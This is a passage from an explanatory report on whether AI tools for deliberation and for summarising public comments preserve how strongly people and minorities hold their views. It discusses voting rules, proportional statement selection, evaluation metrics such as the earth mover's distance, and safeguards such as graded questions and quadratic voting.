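The discussions also changed people's opinions. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge similarly. An official who sees only the final statement may therefore find more agreement than the group began with, and will not know who changed their minds.

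The researchers got similar results with a sample of 200 people representative of the UK population. They acknowledge that a system that deals with each person separately loses the non-verbal cues of a meeting, which would include a shaking voice. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the study, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

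### Why rankings hide strong opposition

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticize the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because it lets a slight majority override a minority. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities had influence on average, but the rule doesn't guarantee them influence in any particular group.

Suppose the hundred commenters consider three statements and would rate each from 1 to 6. The table compares 40 strong opponents with 40 mild ones:

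| Statement | 60 supporters | 40 strong opponents | 40 mild opponents | Mean with strong opponents | Mean with mild opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule as written | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Adopt it but exempt small shops | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Drop the rule | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Strong and mild opponents rank the statements in the same order, with dropping the rule first and adopting it as written last. The Schulze method therefore gives the same result in both cases, and the rule as written wins because 60 people prefer it to each alternative. However, the exemption has the highest mean rating when the opponents are strong, while the rule as written has the highest when they are mild.

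Using the mean would bring back the problem of comparing one person's 6 with another's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an essay by some of the machine's creators, makes this objection and warns that people could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings limit exaggeration because nobody can put a statement lower than last. They also prevent an honest person with a great deal to lose from showing how much is at stake.

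### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues propose keeping rankings but giving minorities a guaranteed veto. If 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, that statement cannot win. More generally, a group *T* among *n* people can block a statement if there is a set *S* of statements that everyone in *T* prefers to it and

μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

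Here μ(*S*) is the share of all possible statements that belong to *S*, and |*T*| is the number of people in the group. A larger tolerance ε makes blocking harder, and ε is zero in the strictest version.

In the example with three statements, the 40 opponents prefer two of the three (67%) to adopting the rule as written. They need to prefer more than 60% of the statements to block it, so they can. The 60 supporters need more than 40%, and they prefer the other two statements to dropping the rule, so they can block that. Only the exemption remains, which is the answer that the strong opponents' ratings would have produced.

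But the mild opponents can also block the rule as written, because the veto depends on rankings too. With 30 opponents instead of 40, the required share of statements rises above 70%, so two out of three are no longer enough, however much those 30 people would suffer. One way to apply the veto is to let each person in turn strike out an equal share of the statements, so a shopkeeper facing ruin can strike out no more than someone who is mildly annoyed.

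The result also depends on which statements are available. Suppose a language model writes ten statements, and six are minor variations on adopting the rule as written. Opponents of the rule prefer only the other four to any of these six, so they may be unable to block those variations. Chooi and colleagues recognise that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the participants.

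Researchers tested voting rules on opinions that ChatGPT generated for invented people, so the results are only suggestive. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group could have blocked. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually did well, but they did less well when the researchers had not properly adapted the model to the population.

### Several statements instead of one

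Generative social choice uses a language model to write a set of statements that represent different people and may contradict one another. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a version called PROSE that needs only people's written comments and a word limit. GPT-4o writes the statements and estimates how much each person would agree with them.

Each person in effect controls an equal share of the word limit. With 80 people and a 160-word limit, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. PROSE starts at the highest level of agreement and looks for a statement that enough people would rate that highly. If it finds one, it adds the statement, sets aside as many supporters as the statement's length requires and continues with everyone else. When it finds no more, it moves down a level.

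If the model's estimates were perfect, no group would be large enough to afford a better statement for all its members than the ones they received. More formally, let *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(α) be person *i*'s agreement with statement α, on a scale from 1 to 6. Let *c*(α) be the statement's length, *B* the word limit and *n* the number of people. The program matches each person to one statement, ω(*i*), and the number of people matched to a statement is proportional to its length. The guarantee rules out any group *S*, statement α and level of agreement θ for which all three of these hold:

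- |*S*| ≥ *c*(α) × *n*/*B*, rounded up to a whole person
- *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*
- *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(ω(*i*)) < θ for everyone in *S*

The matching rule prevents a summary from misleading readers about how many people hold each opinion. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a summary that gives each opinion one sentence could suggest an even split. The rule would give the majority opinion nine-tenths of the words.

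### What graded agreement records

Ratings from 1 to 6 can capture a difference that votes and rankings miss. A mild opponent might rate "This rule would ruin small shops" at 3, while a shopkeeper facing closure would rate it at 6. If the shopkeepers' statement says only that they have concerns, they may rate it at 3. The guarantee then entitles them to a stronger statement if there are enough of them.

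But people can agree strongly with a statement without caring much about the outcome. Someone could rate "The application form is too long" at 6 because it is plainly true, then forget about the form. The ratings convey intensity only when the statements express it and the model can correctly infer from a comment how strong a statement its writer would accept. If a shopkeeper writes politely, for example, the model might underestimate their agreement with a statement that uses the word "ruin".

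Such mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the model's estimates can be off by one point in either direction but the model otherwise works perfectly, the last condition changes from θ to θ − 2. The guarantee could then hold even if people who would rate a strong statement 6 received one they rate 4. Two points may be the difference between "This would ruin us" and "We have reservations". Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can give a stronger guarantee with estimates this inaccurate.

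They compared PROSE with several alternatives, including a single prompt that gave GPT-4o all the comments and asked for a proportional set of opinions. A separate use of GPT-4o rated each person's agreement with the results from 1 to 6:

| Comments | People | Mean rating, PROSE | Mean rating, single prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
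| Birth control reviews, only high, low and middle ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 80 | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Ideas for the city of Bowling Green, from Polis | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

A violation is a test statement that a large enough group would have preferred to the statements its members were assigned. PROSE did better on every set, so a single prompt asking a model to be proportional does not seem to be enough. But no participants rated the statements, and the estimates PROSE used correlated only weakly with the ratings in the table. The means are also close to the middle of the scale, which suggests many people would have found their statement only a partial match.

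Some evidence from people supports this general approach. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) with a nationally representative sample, in which a summary based on a social-choice method made participants feel better represented than Polis's summary did.

### Small groups with a great deal to lose

Proportional representation guarantees each group space in the summary in proportion to its size. In a 200-word summary of the hundred commenters, the 40 opponents get 80 words, enough to explain clearly what they fear. If 40 shopkeepers are among 100,000 commenters and the summary has 500 words, they get a fifth of one word. A 20-word statement would need 4,000 supporters to be guaranteed a place. The summary might still describe the shopkeepers' situation if many others agreed with a statement about it, but proportional representation doesn't guarantee that.

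The same 40 shops would close in either case. Proportionality is a reasonable way to divide limited space when everyone has about the same at stake, and it makes exaggeration less useful because a group cannot gain space by sounding desperate. But an agency looking for serious harms would have to find the 40 shops another way, such as by searching separately for severe personal stakes or using quadratic voting, the credit system that Cavaillé and colleagues tested.

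### When readers mistake common ground for public opinion

The creators of these platforms can reply that a consensus statement has a different purpose from a summary of opinion. People who disagree often have to act together, and a list of everything that angers them may not help. Tessler and colleagues add that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse one because it records their disagreement fairly. A town deciding on a licence fee, for example, could use the finding that most people on both sides would accept an exemption for small shops.

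The statement can mislead someone who did not take part. Gelauff notes that organisers, journalists and researchers routinely present Polis's groups as a finding about the public. Revel and Pénigaud warn against mistaking the output of such systems for the collective judgment. They compare the output to a compass, which helps people decide where to go but does not prescribe a route. An official who reads that both sides accept the exemption could reasonably conclude that the dispute is nearly over, even though some opponents accepted it only because they expected to lose.

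This risk may increase with group size. Some of the Habermas Machine's creators warned in a 2025 essay that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. People with opposing views can all endorse "The fee should be fair to small businesses", including the shopkeeper who thinks any fee would be unfair.

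## How to measure whether strength of opinion survives

To test whether a summary preserves strength of opinion, researchers have to compare how strongly commenters felt with how strongly a reader of the summary thinks they felt. Most published evaluations don't make this comparison, so a summary can score well on them while making firm opposition look mild.

### What the usual scores miss

Stance accuracy ignores degree altogether, so it would be 100% for a reader who mistook 40 firm opponents for people with reservations.

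Factual checks catch exaggeration better than softening. A softened sentence usually passes because it follows from the stronger one it replaced. If a shopkeeper writes that a fee would ruin her, it is true that she "raised concerns about the fee". If she had only raised concerns, a summary saying the fee would ruin her would fail the check. In the browser study, Xia and colleagues had a model split each summary into sentences and judge whether the article supported each one. On average, the articles supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted only 2.5%, yet the same summaries toned down more than half of the angry articles. A developer who relies on factual checks therefore has a reason to prefer the milder wording.

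Other evaluations use embeddings to score how closely a summary resembles its sources. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, judge summaries of reviews and political posts by topic coverage and cosine similarity. But embeddings can fail to distinguish even opposite opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* tested this with 875 opinions from deliberation platforms. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each opinion, one that kept the wording but reversed the stance and one that kept the stance but changed the wording. The best of four standard embedding models placed the version with the same stance closer to the original only 48.3% of the time, and two of the models did so less than 10% of the time.

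That experiment tested which side people took, not how strongly they felt. There is less evidence on strength of feeling, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that researchers have studied hedging in embeddings even less than negation. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives a small example based on the claim that someone called Alice has administrator access. Versions with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" added scored 0.91 to 0.92 for similarity to the confident statement, slightly higher than a confident paraphrase, which scored 0.90.

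The example makes it plausible that "some concern about the fee" and "strong opposition to the fee" would score close together, but does not prove it. The example covers only one claim and one embedding model, and it uses hedges, which change how certain a claim sounds, not how much anyone cares. Testing a few hundred pairs of statements that differ only in strength of opinion would show whether such pairs do score close together.

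Better embeddings would not remove the problem entirely. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* models people and statements as points in a space of opinions, where people like a statement less the farther it is from them. In one dimension, the part of cosine similarity that reflects opinion is the product of the person's position and the statement's position. Suppose a mild supporter and a mild statement are both at 0.5, and a strong statement is at 0.9. The mild statement is closer to the supporter, but its product is 0.25 and the strong statement's is 0.45, so this part of the similarity is higher for the strong statement. The example assumes that positions reflect strength of opinion, which the researchers did not test.

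### A direct test

In a direct test, several people would rate the strength of each comment, for instance from −2 to +2. Other people would read only the summary and estimate what percentage of commenters belong at each score. No published study appears to have run this test on public comments.

Researchers could compare the two distributions with the earth mover's distance, a close relative of the Wasserstein-2 distance in the Canadian audit. It multiplies the share of people who have to move by the number of points they move. On this scale, it is

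*W* = Σ |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)|, summed over *k* = −2, −1, 0 and 1

Here *F*(*k*) is the share of commenters who actually scored *k* or lower, and *G*(*k*) is the share a reader estimates. In the example of the hundred commenters, the weakened summary led a reader to place the 40 opponents at −1 instead of −2. *F*(−2) is 0.4 and *G*(−2) is 0, and the two are equal at every other score. The distance is therefore 0.4, which is equivalent to moving 40% of the commenters by one point.

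| What the reader pictures | People on the correct side | Distance, all commenters | Distance, opponents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at +1, 40 at −1 (weakening) | 100% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 90 at +1, 10 at −2 (wrong proportions) | 70% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Everyone at +1 (omission) | 60% | 1.2 | Cannot be calculated |

Weakening has the smallest overall distance because softening an opponent's position moves it one point, while turning an opponent into a supporter moves it three. An evaluator who looked only at the overall distance would rate the weakened summary the best of these. Calculating the distance within each side shows the loss of intensity.

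*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often people and models discuss different topics. That measure suits topics, which have no natural order. For strength of opinion, it would give the same result whether a reader moved the 40 opponents from −2 to −1 or to +2. The earth mover's distance accounts for how far they moved, so it would be 0.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

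One of the measures in *SelfReflect* (2025) already applies this kind of distance to summaries. A model splits a summary into mutually exclusive statements with probabilities, and software then matches them to a sample of answers so that the total distance is as small as possible. The answers come from a language model, not the public, but the comparison works the same way.

The distance does not show whether a summary made opinions look stronger or weaker. If a summary made 40 mild opponents sound furious, the distance would also be 0.4, so researchers should also report the change in average strength, ignoring sides. In the example, it falls from 1.4 to 1.0. The distance can also be zero when a reader knows how many people hold each opinion but is wrong about who they are, for example if the reader thinks customers are desperate and shopkeepers only mildly annoyed when the reverse is true.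 Asking about each group separately would reveal that mistake.

Readers would make some errors even with an excellent summary, so the test needs two comparison groups. One group would read the comments, or a random sample of them, and the other would read only the proposal and guess. Suppose the average distance is 0.2 for people who read the comments, 0.7 for those who guess and 0.4 for those who read the summary. Reading the comments then removes 0.5 points of error, and reading the summary removes 0.3, or 60% as much. Researchers should calculate each reader's distance before averaging, because otherwise one person's overestimate of the opposition can cancel out another's underestimate.

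### A paired test

A paired test is less affected by differences in how people use rating scales. Researchers would take a set of real comments and write a mild and a strong version of each, keeping the side and the subject the same. A model would summarise the mild versions and the strong versions separately, with identical instructions, and readers would say which summary came from the stronger set. If they were right only half the time, they would have learned nothing about strength from the summaries. No published study seems to have run this test on public comments.

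With 100 independent judgments, guessing would produce 40 to 60 correct answers about 95% of the time, so a small study could miss a slight difference. Each judgment should use a new pair of summaries, because a model's wording varies from run to run. Readers could also rate both summaries for strength of opinion. If the two sets of comments differ by one point and the summaries by 0.2, a fifth of the difference has survived.

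Adding "very" to the strong versions would not be enough. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that degree adverbs changed people's ratings of phrases only slightly on average, and not always in the expected direction. For example, "certainly" made "important" more positive but "hope" less positive. Before anyone summarises the two sets, other readers should confirm that they can tell the sets apart. Otherwise a poor result could be caused by the comments rather than the summariser.

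The strong versions could also come in two kinds. One would keep the facts and make the language angrier. The other would stay polite but raise the stakes, so that a fee that "would cost me a little" becomes one that "would close my shop". A model that preserved only the angry language would pass with the first kind but fail with the second, because an official reading its summary would not learn that shops might close.

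Results in one language may not hold in another. Krasitskii and colleagues cite their earlier finding that summaries weaken sentiment across languages, and that the effect varies with the complexity of a language's word forms. A country that consults the public in English and French would need to test summaries in both.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested certainty in a similar way in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels, and rated which was more certain on a five-point scale. It rated each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory answers as ties.

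The models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of their rewrites. For some models, the share reached 75% when they rewrote findings as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Better instructions reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

Researchers could use the same procedure to measure strength by asking a different question, but they could not assume the same result. "This might close my shop" is uncertain but describes a serious loss, while "this will definitely add a minute to the form" is certain but describes a small burden. A model could turn the shopkeeper's sentence into "this will affect small businesses", making the claim firmer and the loss smaller. An evaluation that combined certainty and strength in one score could miss both changes. Belem and colleagues validated their judge only on pairs that make the same underlying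 claim, so comparing a whole docket with its summary would require new checks.

### Who should rate strength

The people who wrote the comments know best how they felt, but their ratings of a summary also depend on their general outlook. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans to write opinions on political and personal questions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight language models' answers represented their views. The researchers predicted each rating from the average of the same person's other seven ratings, and were off by only 0.70 points on average. The best model judge, which also had the person's written opinion, was off by 0.66.

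People who felt well represented by one answer evidently tended to feel well represented by the others. Researchers therefore learn little about a summary from a commenter's single rating of 3, and would learn more by asking the same person to rate several summaries. Commenters also have an interest in seeing their own side described forcefully, so a low rating does not always mean a summary is too mild.

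Independent readers are in much the same position as an official who has only the summary, but they often disagree. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of 240 pairs of texts. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 0.25 is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of *n* raters has a reliability of

0.25*n* / (1 + 0.25(*n* − 1))

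Reaching 0.8 would take twelve raters per comment. People may find strength easier to judge than certainty, but using only two raters per comment would be risky. Twelve ratings for each of 1,000 comments would mean 12,000 ratings, which explains the appeal of using models as judges.

In Belem and colleagues' study, the model judge's ratings matched the average of people's ratings better than a typical individual's did (a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.34), though far from perfectly. An older type of classifier did worse. It gave high scores to almost everything, which made moderate certainty hard to distinguish from high certainty. A judge of opinion strength with the same flaw would struggle to tell −1 from −2.

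Even a judge that is accurate on average can favour a particular model. On 15 of the questions in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, the model judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first of eight models for how many viewpoints it represented, while people's ratings put it seventh. The researchers report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge and people, but each test behind that average replaced the human ratings of one model and kept them for the other seven. Ranking all eight by the judge's published scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. People's scores for the models were close together, so small errors could change the order. Still, an agency that relied on the judge's ranking could choose one of the summarisers people rated lowest.

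There is little direct evidence about how judges treat emotional text. The browser study, for example, checked its model's ratings of anger against only one person's. Belem and colleagues cite research showing that hedges and similar wording can sway models' judgments of accuracy. Emotional words might sway their judgments of strength of opinion in the same way.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. A check on strength of opinion should include polite comments from people who could lose a business and furious ones about minor inconveniences. If people rate the polite comments as stronger and the judge rates the furious ones as stronger, the judge is measuring anger instead of strength of opinion.

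### Comparing models with human writers

A distance of 0.4 means little on its own, because a civil servant's summary of the same comments might also score 0.4. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) found that human summaries reflected common opinions less than half as well as possible, and that a simple algorithm did twice as well as the human summaries. A human-written baseline can therefore show whether a model is better or worse than current practice, but it is not an upper limit on how well a model can do.

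A human baseline also helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when people revised student essays, the amount of emotional language typically changed by less than 5%, while models added much more. Revising an essay evidently does not require a large change. Nobody has established the equivalent figure for people who summarise public comments.

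In an early comparison of AI and human summaries of public submissions, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B for Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), in January and February 2024. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms (Language Log, *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*). Five ASIC employees scored its summaries and human-written ones without being told that AI had produced any of them. The human summaries received 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's received 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

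ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the model had produced "a bland summary" that was not misleading. Amazon was harsher in its draft report, where it said that some of the summaries contained misleading information. Longo's complaint could describe a loss of strength of opinion, but the reported scores do not measure that separately. Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected they were in an AI trial, and the testers had spent only a week improving the model and its instructions. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable.

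*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than the GPT and Claude summaries for coherence. Someone asked only which summary reads better might therefore choose the less informative one. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew in a further test with newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training. The study did not measure whether the summaries preserved strength of opinion.

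*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compares model-assisted analyses of public opinion with authoritative human reports. The analyses recovered many of the reports' main themes, but an analysis can recover a theme without capturing how strongly people felt about it.

The people who write the baseline should not see the model's work first, because that could inflate the agreement between the two, as it may have done in the Department for Transport's tests. The human and model summaries should also be the same length, since a two-page summary has room for details that a six-sentence one does not.

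### What viewpoint-diversity benchmarks would add

Other benchmarks measure whether a text represents a range of opinions. The one by Poole-Dayan and colleagues takes its name from the Overton window, here meaning the range of reasonable answers to a question. Participants voted on one another's statements, and software grouped those who voted alike, much as Polis does. The benchmark counts a viewpoint as covered if the people in its group give the text an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for a question is

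number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it would raise the score to about 0.66, because the missing viewpoints are mostly uncommon.

The eight models averaged 0.35 to 0.41 on the unweighted score. They were answering questions, not summarising comments, so these figures do not measure how much summaries leave out.

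If researchers applied the method to a docket, the people concerned could say whether the summary had left them out. The method would be less useful for detecting weakened opinions, because a group's average rating can hide the ratings of its most affected members. Suppose 35 mild opponents rate a summary 5 and five desperate shopkeepers in the same group rate it 1. The average is 4.5, so the benchmark counts the group's viewpoint as covered. Researchers could also ask each person whether the summary shows how strongly they feel, and examine the lowest ratings as well as the average.

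*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) criticises the score for always improving when a text includes more perspectives, even though longer texts are harder to read. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that evaluators need to check that people hold the viewpoints in a text, and count paraphrases of the same viewpoint only once. For summaries, a fixed word limit would make the comparison fairer.

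*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. This method could reveal when a summary weakens opinions, if the claims stay specific. For example, the summary "commenters raised concerns about cost" does not cover the claim "the fee would close my shop". But if the software first reduces the shopkeeper's comment to "the fee is a burden", the same summary will count as covering it.

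Coverage-based fairness compares how well a summary covers different groups of documents. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) explains one such measure, Equal Coverage. Software estimates the probability that the summary covers each document and subtracts the average probability for all documents. It averages these differences within each group, then averages the absolute values of the groups' results.

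Researchers could group comments by strength and compare how well a summary covers each group. Suppose the summary covers each of 60 mild comments with a probability of 0.7 and each of 40 strong ones with a probability of 0.4. The average across all comments is 0.58, so the groups differ from it by +0.12 and −0.18. The Equal Coverage value is the average size of these differences, 0.15, and a value of zero would mean equal treatment. Coverage Parity, a related measure in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024), combines the differences from many sets of documents. It could show whether a tool regularly gives strong comments less coverage, which a single docket cannot establish. Both measures could still miss weakened opinions if the software counts "raised concerns" as covering a letter about losing a shop.

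Other measures compare each position's share of the summary with its share of the sources. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) splits summaries into statements that each express one opinion, and one of its measures classifies each statement by side. Researchers could adapt this measure to use five levels of strength instead of two sides, but counting statements can mislead. For example, "Sixty people mildly support the rule. Forty strongly oppose it" could accurately summarize the views of a hundred commenters, but the measure would count one statement for each side, record an even split and mark the summary as unfair.

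## Safeguards for strongly held and minority views

Agencies can protect strong and unusual opinions when they collect comments, when software summarises them, when staff check the summary and when they publish it. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on public comments, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, product reviews and mathematical proofs.

### Asking commenters how much they care

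The most direct safeguard is to ask people how much a proposal would affect them. A comment form could have them rate the effect from 0 to 10 and describe what would change for them. Answering both questions would take about a minute. A shopkeeper who writes politely about a proposed fee could answer 10 without having to sound desperate, and software could report her rating even if the summary of her letter came out mild. But it is easy to exaggerate, and someone who finds the fee merely annoying could also answer 10. Officials could compare each rating with the description that came with it.

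Another option is to ask people which of two versions of a rule they prefer, and whether they prefer it strongly or slightly. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that the second answer adds a great deal of information. They represent each person's preferences as a list of numbers, θ, which shows how much the person cares about each feature of a policy and in which direction. A second list, *q*, describes how two options differ, so θ · *q* is how much better the person thinks the first option is. A plain choice shows only whether θ · *q* is at least 0, while a graded choice also shows whether it is at least some threshold τ between 0 and 1.

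If researchers ask each person one plain question, and vary the question from person to person, they can work out the average preference but not how far people differ from it. In one hypothetical town, half the residents passionately favour a licence fee, half passionately oppose it, and nobody cares much about parking charges. In a neighbouring town, parking charges divide people in the same way and nobody cares much about the fee. Any plain question would split both towns about evenly, because people who barely care must still pick a side. But if residents were asked whether they strongly favour the fee, half of the first town would say yes and almost nobody in the second would. Asking each person one graded question like this is enough to recover the full range of preferences, for almost any threshold of strength.

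That is a proof, not an experiment with real commenters. It assumes that question writers can produce a comparison for any mix of features, and that everyone means the same thing by "strongly". It also gives every person's list a length of 1, so people can differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall.

### Quadratic voting with 16 credits

In quadratic voting, exaggeration is expensive because *k* votes on one issue cost *k*² credits from a fixed budget:

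| Votes on one issue | Total credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

Someone with 16 credits can cast four votes on one issue or two votes on each of four issues. Because each further vote costs more than the last, a person who cares about several issues does best to spread the credits. If a vote on issue *i* is worth *u*<sub>*i*</sub> to someone who spends a whole budget *B*, and fractions of votes are allowed, the best number of votes on that issue is

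*u*<sub>*i*</sub> × √*B* / √(Σ*u*<sub>*j*</sub>²)

Votes are then proportional to intensity. If every vote cost one credit instead, a voter would do best to put all 16 on the issue that mattered most to them, so a slight preference would look like an overriding concern.

Suppose the hundred commenters vote on four proposals at once. The 60 mild supporters of the rule care about all four equally and cast two votes on each. The 40 strong opponents care only about the rule and cast four votes against it. The rule receives 120 votes for and 160 against, although supporters outnumber opponents.

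This works only because the supporters have something else to spend their credits on. If the rule were the only issue, everyone would cast four votes on it, and the result would be 240 to 160, the same split as a head count. An agency with a single proposal could let people divide their credits among its provisions, such as the fee, the deadline and the exemption. It would learn which provision mattered most to each person, but not whether the rule as a whole mattered to them.

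The best evidence that such votes reflect real stakes is still the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, in which the votes predicted donations better than an ordinary scale did. But the participants were only answering a survey. People trying to defeat one rule have more reason to vote strategically, because an agency might act on the result.

Equal budgets also hide some differences in how strongly people feel. A shopkeeper who would be ruined by either of two proposals has to split her credits between them, so she appears to care less about each than someone who is worried about only one. The system rewards fake identities, because one person who spends 16 credits on an issue gets four votes, while someone posing as 16 people can spend one credit under each name and get 16 votes.

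Agencies would therefore have to check who is voting, which they rarely do with comments. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov accepted a count of the people each comment represented without checking it. Marcum and Haddad first suspected that the government had fixed this because of a contentious Census Bureau proposal. Despite heavy campaigning, the gap between comments received and comments published stayed fairly steady. Outsiders could compare the same two numbers to look for inflated counts elsewhere.

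A question on a form can't reach people who never see the form. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposed rule to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. If each of those comments had included a rating of 10 out of 10, the authority would have known no more about how local people felt. It would have learned more from a survey of a random sample, at greater expense.

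### Choosing which comments the model reads

A model's summary can depend on which comments it receives. Marozzo and Iannicelli used stratified sampling to choose them. Their software classified each opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic, then selected a small set in which each class kept roughly its original share. GPT-5 summarised the selected opinions. The researchers tested the method on Amazon and Tripadvisor reviews and on posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

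With 20 opinions, the topics in the stratified samples matched those in the full collection with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.57 for random samples. Their summaries were also closer to a summary of the full collection, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.87 instead of 0.77. The model read about 97.5% less text. Samples balanced only by sentiment scored 0.56 on topics, no better than random ones. Adding topic raised the score to 0.66, and adding emotion raised it to 0.68.

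These results are good evidence that a small, well-chosen sample can preserve the main topics. They are weaker evidence about strength of opinion, because the samples were compared with the same model's summary of the full collection. If that summary understated how strongly commenters felt, a sample that reproduced it would still score well.

Rare opinions can even be less likely to be included than in a random sample. Two of the three sampling methods set a quota for each class by multiplying its share of the comments by the sample size and rounding the result. Suppose 15 of 1,000 commenters expect to close their shops, and the software treats them as a separate class. Their quota in a sample of 20 is 0.3, which rounds to zero, so none of their comments reach the model. A random sample would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. The software also favours opinions that contain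 many of the most common topic words, which puts unusual comments at a disadvantage.

An agency could give every class at least one place in the sample and add classes for strength of opinion, so that both mild and strong opponents appear. But one shopkeeper would then make up 5% of the sample while representing 1.5% of commenters. The agency would need to tell the model how many people each comment represents, or the model might overstate how common the shopkeeper's view is.

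### Telling the model how common each view is

Huang and colleagues tested REFER, a prompting method they developed, which tells a model to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a balanced summary that reflects those frequencies. They based the idea on evidence from psychology that people often reason more accurately about "30 out of 100" than about an abstract probability.

They used sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets, divided evenly or three to one. One measure compares the share of statements on each side in the summary with the share in the sources, and lower scores are fairer. The table shows the effect of adding the counting step to a prompt that already told the model to think step by step:

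| Model | Reviews, no counting | Reviews, counting | Tweets, no counting | Tweets, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | 30.7 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | 28.0 | 38.4 | 33.0 |

Counting made the summaries fairer in six of the ten comparisons, once only slightly, and less fair in four. In one example, the smallest model skipped the counting. A version with several copies of a model working together, including a counter, a judge and an editor, also had mixed results. All five models are old by now, and current ones would probably count more reliably, but 30 tweets are also much easier to count than 30,000 comments.

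On a second measure, almost exactly two thirds of the tweet summaries counted as unfair with nearly every prompt. Two thirds of the tweet sets were also unevenly split between the two sides. Summaries that gave each side about half the space regardless of the mix would produce this figure, but so might a measure that could not tell the sides apart. The word "balanced" in the prompt may not help, since it could lead a model to give each side equal space.

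The fairest summaries came from prompts that gave the model the true numbers. Most people who summarise reviews don't have them, but an agency that has labelled every comment by stance does. Its software could put "60 of 100 comments support the rule and 40 oppose it" into the prompt instead of making the model count. If the labels also recorded strength, the prompt could add that the support is mild and the opposition strong. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but the experiment would be inexpensive.

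### Reporting strength beside the count

A summary can include a number for how strongly people hold a view, as well as for how many hold it. For example, it could read, "340 commenters objected to the burden on small businesses, and 40 of them expect to close." This is barely longer than a sentence about the whole group, and an official can see from it that some commenters face a much more serious loss than paperwork. Software should calculate both figures from the labels so that they don't depend on the model's choice of words.

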